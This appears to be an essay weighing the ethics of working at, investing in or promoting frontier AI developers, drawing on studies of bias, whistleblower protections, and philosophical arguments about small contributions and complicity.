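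On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that AI's power was growing faster than people's ability to control it. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that some employees wanted their companies to stop training new models, and that some feared executives would put commercial interests first. Six days later, Anthropic postponed its next model. The employees' fears may not have caused the postponement, since Anthropic had already delayed training a recent model to improve security, and Amodei had been calling for a slowdown since September. Employees' fears, executives' own fears, the accidents and the threat of regulation were all reasons to slow down.

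Employees' clearest contribution was information. Outsiders can't examine an unreleased model, so the public knew about these doubts only because people close to the work described them, and most of those people had to do so anonymously.

Even a small influence on a pause could matter more than an engineer's ordinary work. Suppose a pause sets OpenAI back ten days, OpenAI accounts for a fifth of the field's progress, and nobody makes up the lost time, so AI arrives two days later. If the 350 or so OpenAI employees who signed the letter made the pause ten percentage points more likely, they delayed AI by almost five hours in expectation, or about 50 seconds each. A year of an engineer's capabilities work brings AI forward by 11 seconds, less than a quarter of that. The signatories would offset a year of such work each if they had made the pause a little over two points more likely. All of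 these inputs are guesses, but with numbers like these, the critic of withdrawal could be right about frontier developers even if employees have little influence, though the argument covers only employees who speak up.

### How people change after joining

One of the 80,000 Hours experts described how an employee might end up saying nothing. Someone joins OpenAI or DeepMind to learn skills for safety work, makes friends among the AI researchers and comes to admire the systems they build. Eventually she agrees that the risk is exaggerated, though she has heard no argument for this that would have convinced her at the start. Another expert had noticed that people at these companies tend to think alignment will be fairly easy, and attributed much of this to motivated reasoning and a wish to fit in.

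This is testimony rather than data, and another possible explanation is that people who already think alignment is easy are more willing to take the job. Those who changed their minds may also have learned something from working with the models, which would make the change reasonable. But experiments on people with no such knowledge have found that being assigned a side is enough to bias them.

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, gave pairs of students the same documents from a lawsuit. One student played an injured motorcyclist and the other played the driver he was suing. Before negotiating, each guessed what a judge had awarded, with a cash bonus for being close. Those playing the motorcyclist still guessed higher. The pairs failed to settle 28% of the time when students learned their roles before reading the documents, compared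 with 6% when they learned them afterwards.

The difference suggests that the bias works largely by changing how people read the evidence. The engineer should therefore write down what she thinks of a developer's safety record before she applies, because once she has an offer she'll read that record as an employee would. The experiment's stakes were tiny and the students hardly cared about the case, so it can't show how strongly years of salary and friendship would affect a professional.

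Disclosure, the usual remedy for a conflict of interest, can make things worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had looked at the jar closely suggested figures. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others if it was high. Those paid for high guesses exaggerated, and did so more when the guessers knew how they were paid. The guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough, so disclosure made their guesses less accurate and earned those advisers more money. The advisers may have felt that a warning entitled them to exaggerate, or they may have been trying to offset the discounting they expected.

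An employee who mentions her shares in Anthropic at the start of a talk hasn't dealt with the problem, because her audience still can't tell how much to discount what she says, and she may not know herself.

### Shares and donors' fortunes

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he believed this would cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. After journalists reported the clause, OpenAI said it wouldn't take such shares from anyone. His refusal made his later warnings more credible, because he had been willing to give up so much money to be free to make them. But few people are willing to do this, so a safeguard shouldn't depend on it. That is presumably why one of the experts advised employees never to become so financially dependent on a job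 that they couldn't leave it.

Donors such as Tallinn have the same conflict on a larger scale. In an exchange among effective altruists, one person compared this to climate donors owning oil companies. Another suggested holding the shares in a charitable fund, as Moskovitz does. The first replied that a donor who hopes to give away a billion dollars still has a reason to oppose a pause that would reduce it to half a billion.

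A third participant felt uneasy about the conflict but thought that selling would be too expensive. If AI companies grew from 5% to 50% of the stock market, their shares would beat the index tenfold, and he doubted that bias could make a donor's money ten times less useful. The 5% looks out of date. If AI companies already make up 30% of the market, growing to 60% would mean beating the index only twofold, and a bias that halved the value of the donations would cancel the gain. Bias could easily do that much damage if a donor funds research that developers like and avoids campaigns for a pause, but the risk is much smaller for a donor who only supports a malaria charity.

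### Safeguards and their limits

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including Kokotajlo, published a letter saying that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address those concerns. Six of them stayed anonymous, according to The Hill. The signatories asked developers not to forbid criticism related to risk and to support a culture of open criticism.

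California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, forbids developers to punish certain employees for telling the authorities about a catastrophic danger, and requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous way to report one internally. These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. One of Ellen's critics had argued that a worried engineer on a capabilities team might see more than the safety staff and be harder to dismiss, but such an engineer may have to rely on more general whistleblower laws.

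Many employees still prefer to hide their names. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the letter's signatures on the day it appeared, when 267 of the 1,134 signatories (nearly a quarter) were anonymous. Some of them may have been avoiding publicity rather than their managers. But the letter made a mild request, and Anthropic's chief executive had signed it himself, so this much anonymity isn't encouraging for anyone who plans to join a developer and argue for something its chief executive opposes.

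Outside review doesn't depend on employees' courage, but it has gaps too. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its safeguards, and the two groups said they hadn't verified this. If reviewers can find a flaw but can't check the repair, they have to take the company's word that it was fixed.

Personal precautions are easier to take, though nobody seems to have tested how well they work. The expert who described the employee's gradual change of mind supported junior capabilities jobs only for people who would keep friends who worry about AI and continue reading about the risks. Another preferred that safety researchers spend part of their careers outside AI developers. A third recommended spending at least 95% of working time on doing the job well and the rest on asking about the company's decisions and objecting to bad ones, because managers listen more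 to criticism from strong performers. That advice suits safety jobs best, because the better someone does a capabilities job, the more they speed up AI.

Before accepting a job at a frontier developer, the engineer could write down what she expects to work on, which decisions she hopes to influence, and what would make her resign, such as a transfer from safety to capabilities or a release that breaks the company's own rules. She should give a copy to a friend who has no stake in the company and review it with him every six months. If after two years she has influenced none of the decisions she listed, the case for taking part no longer applies to her, though her new skills may still be useful elsewhere.

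## When a small effect should still rule out an action

An engineer who decides in advance what would make her resign believes that some things are wrong to take part in, even if her own part is small. The estimates so far don't show which things those are. A year of work on legal software brings AI forward by about a second, and a saver's index fund does so by less than a hundredth of a second a year. Some people think effects this small settle the question. Others give four reasons why an action that changes almost nothing could still be wrong, and the reasons don't all count against the same actions.

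### Tiny effects on an enormous harm

In the forum thread *Ethical AI investments?*, an investor reported selling shares in Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta after watching an interview with Yudkowsky. The investor didn't expect this to slow AI, but didn't "want to invest in the end of humanity". One reader replied that investors can reasonably treat the effect as zero unless they're investing a very large sum. Another objected that a low probability of having an effect doesn't make the expected effect negligible.

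The first reader then tried to estimate the effect of selling $300,000 of Microsoft shares. The sale might lower the share price by a cent for a month, making Microsoft look very slightly riskier to lenders. If a $200 fall in the share price would raise Microsoft's interest rate by two percentage points, a one-cent fall lasting a month would cost it about $5,000 in extra interest on $60 billion of debt. If a tenth of Microsoft's spending goes to AI, the sale would reduce its AI spending by $500. The reader was comfortable calling that negligible, but admitted that the margin of error was larger than the estimate.

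A small effect isn't negligible if the stakes are as high as worried people think. If delaying AI by a year would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, $500 of AI spending would cause about 0.0175 expected deaths, after subtracting the lives that earlier AI would save. That is like a 1 in 57 chance of killing someone, and we would call a driver reckless for taking that chance on the way home. But the investor could offset this harm by giving about $90 to a charity that saves a life for $5,000. An expected-value calculation should include even tiny effects, weighted by the stakes, though other benefits can outweigh them.

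This calculation assumes that small contributions have small effects on average, although a developer doesn't buy a fraction of a data centre each time someone pays a fee. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, uses the example of a shopper buying a chicken to explain why the assumption may be sound. Suppose the butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens for every 25 he sells. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 causes farmers to raise and kill 25 more birds. The shopper doesn't know whether her purchase will trigger an order, so its expected effect is 1/25 × 25, or one chicken. A bigger crate wouldn't change this, because the chance of triggering an order would fall in proportion to the number of extra chickens ordered.

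Kagan adds a correction. If 67 people buy a chicken that day, the butcher orders two crates. He would also have ordered two for 66, so none of the 67 made a difference, not even the 50th. If exactly 75 people buy one, any of them could have prevented the third crate by staying away. The shopper's chance of belonging to a group whose size is a multiple of 25 is still 1 in 25, so the expected effect is the same. But Kagan accepts that if she somehow knew that exactly 66 other people would buy a chicken, she could buy hers without adding to the suffering.

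In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) objects that people often do know something of this sort. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. A customer knows that sales will almost certainly fall well short of 18,000, so buying one shirt leads Richard to print close to zero extra shirts in expectation, rather than one. Budolfson thinks spare stock in real supply chains absorbs single purchases in much the same way. Alastair Norcross, who has made the same kind of calculation as Kagan, argues that objections based on the complexity of supply chains fail.

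Unlike Richard's business, AI spending is growing too fast to stay below a threshold for long. Suppose a developer approves a new data centre at the first quarterly meeting after its total fees reach $10 billion, and it collects $10 million a day. An extra $100,000 gets it to $10 billion about 14 minutes sooner. The chance that a meeting falls within those 14 minutes is only about one in 9,000, but if one does, the developer approves the data centre three months sooner. On average, the extra money brings approval forward by about 14 minutes, just as if the developer had responded to every dollar. Budolfson's objection is stronger when something other than fees determines the date, such as a shortage of chips or a safety pause.

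On these figures, the engineer's year of work causes one or two expected deaths, which she could make up for by donating $5,000 to $10,000. The saver would need to donate about $50 a year. The speaker's talk to 300 people causes about one expected death, but she may not need to donate anything if the talk makes a good law very slightly more likely.

### Adding the contributions together

Another reader of the investment thread compared buying Google shares to voting for Hitler and excusing it by saying that one vote is unlikely to decide the result. The reader who had made the $500 estimate answered that such a vote gains the voter nothing unless he wants a Nazi government, whereas shares earn money. This reply isn't quite enough, because most people would still think it wrong to sell the vote to a party official for $100, even in a district that the party was certain to win.

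The analogy depends on the idea that people who cause a disaster together are each responsible for it, even if none of them could have prevented it alone. In a well-known example that Kagan adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a thousand people each control a switch on a machine that sends current through a victim. No single switch adds enough current for him to feel the difference, but when all thousand are on he is in agony, even though it seems that no one has hurt him. Budolfson traces Parfit's discussion of such cases to work by Jonathan Glover in 1975.

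Kagan argues that this case is impossible as described. If the victim reports no pain with every switch off and pain with every switch on, his answer must change somewhere in between. So at least one switch makes a difference he can feel, and everyone who flips a switch risks flipping that one. Likewise, if an extra year of delay would prevent extinction, some second in that year must make the difference, even though nobody could say which. The seconds may differ in value, but they can't all be worthless if the year is worth something.

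If Kagan is right, the fact that a harm is done jointly gives people no reason to refuse to take part beyond the expected effect of their own contribution. One alternative is to divide the harm equally among everyone who contributed. Kagan rejects this because dividing good outcomes the same way can justify helping where help isn't needed. Suppose five people save 25 lives together when four would have been enough. Equal division credits each of them with five lives, so the fifth could justify staying with the group instead of going to save someone else who will otherwise die. A safety researcher could likewise claim part of the credit for her team's results even if the team would have done just as well without her.

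Alternatively, perhaps everyone who worries about AI has a duty as a group to stop supplying it with labour and money. Kagan thinks it is unclear whether each member inherits such a duty, or what she should do if it conflicts with her individual duties. If an engineer turns down a job while everyone else carries on, there is no boycott for her to be part of.

Nefsky, in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, discusses choices that together matter greatly although no single one seems to make a difference. She thinks a person can still make a contribution that isn't superfluous. That would give the engineer a reason to join an organised refusal that had a real chance of succeeding, even if no one could yet tell whether her participation was necessary. The saver has a similar reason to back a campaign for his pension fund to sell its AI shares, if he thinks the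 sale would achieve something. The speaker can do more than either, because she can ask 300 people to support the same law.

### Choosing for everyone who reasons alike

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a 2023 post from the AI safety company Conjecture, warns that if every safety researcher excused small accelerations because others would soon do the same work, the accelerations would quickly add up. Critics have made a similar point about Tallinn's investments in AI companies, and he has conceded that it is fair from the standpoint of functional decision theory (Yudkowsky and Soares, *Functional Decision Theory*, 2017). People who follow this theory treat a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would lead to the best outcome. When several people's decisions come from the same function, each person is in effect choosing for all of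 them.

Tallinn uses the term loosely, to mean that people should judge a policy by how it would work for everyone in a similar position. He thinks that he and Wei Dai are plausibly similar enough for this to apply. Dai, whose refusal to invest in Anthropic had prompted the concession, didn't want the argument made on his behalf. He had refused on ordinary moral grounds, which didn't depend on the theory. He said he was very confused about how to apply such theories in practice, and guessed that there is hardly any logical link between one person's decisions and another's. Even two investors who worry about AI differ in their tolerance for risk, their moral beliefs and their trust in a company's founders. He suspected that, if someone worked out the mathematics, the people whose decisions truly matched his would be little more than copies of himself in other possible universes.

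Someone else in the exchange added that functional decision theory could only influence people who believe in it. An investor who refuses because of the theory would have invested without it, so investors who don't accept it will still invest. Another participant thought that partial similarity should still matter to some extent.

Dai's objection seems right, but even if a thousand savers did decide alike, it isn't obvious that they should sell. Together they would cut AI spending a thousand times as much as one saver would, but they would also give up a thousand times as much money for donations, so the comparison would be the same. Choosing a policy for many people gives a different answer only when their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects.

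With jobs, the combined effect can be larger than the sum of the individual effects. The legal software firm can easily replace one engineer, and probably a tenth of all the candidates, but it couldn't replace them if nearly all declined. The same applies to the proposed boycott of Anthropic, whose first researchers were even harder to replace. With talks, the combined effect is probably smaller than the sum, because investors learn less from the hundredth demonstration of a model than from the first. People can agree on a policy by discussing it, even if their decisions aren't linked in any deeper way.

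### George's job in weapons research

Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism for and against*, describes a chemist called George who has just finished his doctorate. George has small children and poor health, and can't find work. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. The older man points out that the laboratory will carry on without George. If George refuses, the job will go to someone with no such scruples, who will probably push the research along faster.

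Williams thought George should refuse the job, even though taking it looks like the obvious choice if only outcomes matter. He held that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. He also thought that some commitments are so central to a person's life that it is absurd to expect him to drop them whenever other people's plans change which action has the best outcome. Demanding this of George would attack his integrity, because his actions would no longer come from his own convictions.

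George's critics could call this squeamishness, and say other people will suffer for it if his replacement helps build a working weapon. Williams replied that to accept this charge, George would have to treat his feelings as mere discomfort, when to him they express a belief that the work is wrong. Calling him squeamish doesn't show the belief is false. But Williams also thought other considerations could outweigh integrity. In his other example, a traveller called Jim can save nineteen captives by shooting a twentieth himself, and Williams supposed that Jim probably should. If George's presence in the laboratory were certain to prevent a massacre, his case would look more like Jim's.

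Williams's argument from integrity also applies to commitments of every kind. Mechanize's founders may care as much about automating work as George does about abolishing nerve gas. So the argument can explain why George should refuse, but it gives him little basis for condemning a colleague who accepts. One commenter on the Conjecture post took a similar view of Anthropic. He thought its expected effect was good but said he wouldn't pursue such a plan himself, partly because of broader moral intuitions.

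An engineer who opposes faster AI and has an offer from Mechanize or a frontier developer is very nearly in George's position, since she would do the work herself. The legal software engineer isn't, because her firm pays a developer, which then decides what to do with the money. Williams uses the distinction between a person's own projects and other people's to explain why George isn't to blame in the same way for what his replacement does. The same distinction makes the developer, not the engineer, mainly responsible for its next model.

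Someone who buys new shares in a young AI company is closer to George than she is. He chooses the company, funds it and hopes it succeeds. Dai recalls that Anthropic's offer gave investors like him no vote, so he would have shared in the company's profits with no say in what it did.

The saver profits from AI, although he chose a pension fund rather than an AI company. One reader of the investment thread thought the consequences gave little reason to sell shares, but still felt it was wrong to profit from actions that might destroy humanity. The reader also pointed out that buying a computer helps Nvidia more directly than holding its shares does. So if the saver is complicit, almost everyone who owns a laptop is too. Budolfson argues that a purchase too small to affect a firm's revenue doesn't support the firm at all. If that's right, the saver isn't helping AI companies. He would still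 be profiting from them, but he could give the profit away if it troubles him.

The speaker would be complicit if she let the developer choose which results to show, or kept quiet about a dangerous flaw to preserve her early access, but not merely for describing a model accurately.

### Should speeding up AI need stronger evidence?

The Conjecture post says that people who see more than a 10% chance that AI causes a catastrophe should demand much stronger evidence before speeding AI up than they would for other trade-offs, and that the case "should be overwhelming". It compares this to theft, which most people think is occasionally necessary but wouldn't excuse just because someone had a plausible argument for it. It adds that people can gain money and prestige by finding reasons to advance AI, and that one group can advance it without asking anyone else.

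The last point is strong. Suppose that publishing a new training technique would do more harm than good, and that each of ten groups who know about it has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking otherwise. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 65%. If stronger evidence cut each group's chance of error to 1%, the chance of publication would fall to about 10%. But this reasoning applies only when one group can do all the damage, whereas one overoptimistic engineer who joins the legal software firm makes AI arrive only a second sooner.

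The post also relies on the claim that a slight increase in progress now can compound into a much earlier catastrophe. A safety researcher who had worked at DeepMind pointed out that the "slight" increase in its graph amounted to a third to a half of the time remaining. He added that, under steady exponential growth, the time saved doesn't grow.

The same researcher doubted that safety researchers are biased towards speeding up AI. He had instead seen discomfort at contributing to a problem that could end humanity, and social pressure to choose safety over capabilities. He wanted critics to argue about the effects of speeding up AI rather than raise the burden of proof. Another participant did feel pulled towards capabilities work, because it was easier to fund and more prestigious, and because he very much wanted to be wrong about the danger. Both men may have described their own surroundings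 correctly, which suggests people should raise the burden of proof most for conclusions that would benefit them. An engineer with a large offer from OpenAI should distrust her reasons for accepting it, but if all her friends would drop her for accepting, she should distrust her reasons for refusing.

A strict standard can also stop useful work. Another commenter estimated the harm from safety research that also helps capabilities. He supposed that safety researchers make up 1% to 10% of all AI researchers, and that their work advances capabilities a tenth as much as if they worked on capabilities directly. He also supposed that a month of faster capabilities does ten times as much harm as a month of faster safety research does good. Multiplying these puts the harm at 1% to 10% of the value of the safety work. A harm of that size might decide between two similar projects, but it wouldn't justify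 abandoning whole subjects. He guessed that ruling out 30% of possible topics would do at least two to four times as much damage as cutting all safety work by 30%. The one-tenth figure is the most disputed of his assumptions. If safety work advances capabilities as much as capabilities work does, the harm rises to between 10% and 100% of the safety work's value.

In their replies, the post's authors said they were mainly worried about people who speed up AI deliberately and justify it as good for safety. The rule is sensible for those people, such as someone who founds a new developer so that a careful one is in the lead, or who joins a capabilities team for the same reason. If the rule covered every indirect contribution, a worried person would need overwhelming evidence to justify even ordinary purchases, such as a laptop.

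A milder standard for small contributions would require the good to be ten times the estimated harm, to allow for self-deception. The engineer would then have to donate $50,000 to $100,000 a year, or do as much good in some other way, which rules out the job for most people. If she is as replaceable as the more generous estimate assumed, $2,500 to $5,000 would be enough, so she should find out how many other good candidates the firm has. The saver would need to give $500, which is less than the extra $600 a year he was assumed to earn from AI shares. The speaker's talk would have to add one in 400,000 to the chance of a law that delays AI by a month, which still seems possible. If the talk would reveal a training technique that developers don't know, the full standard should apply, and she should consult other people who know the technique before deciding.
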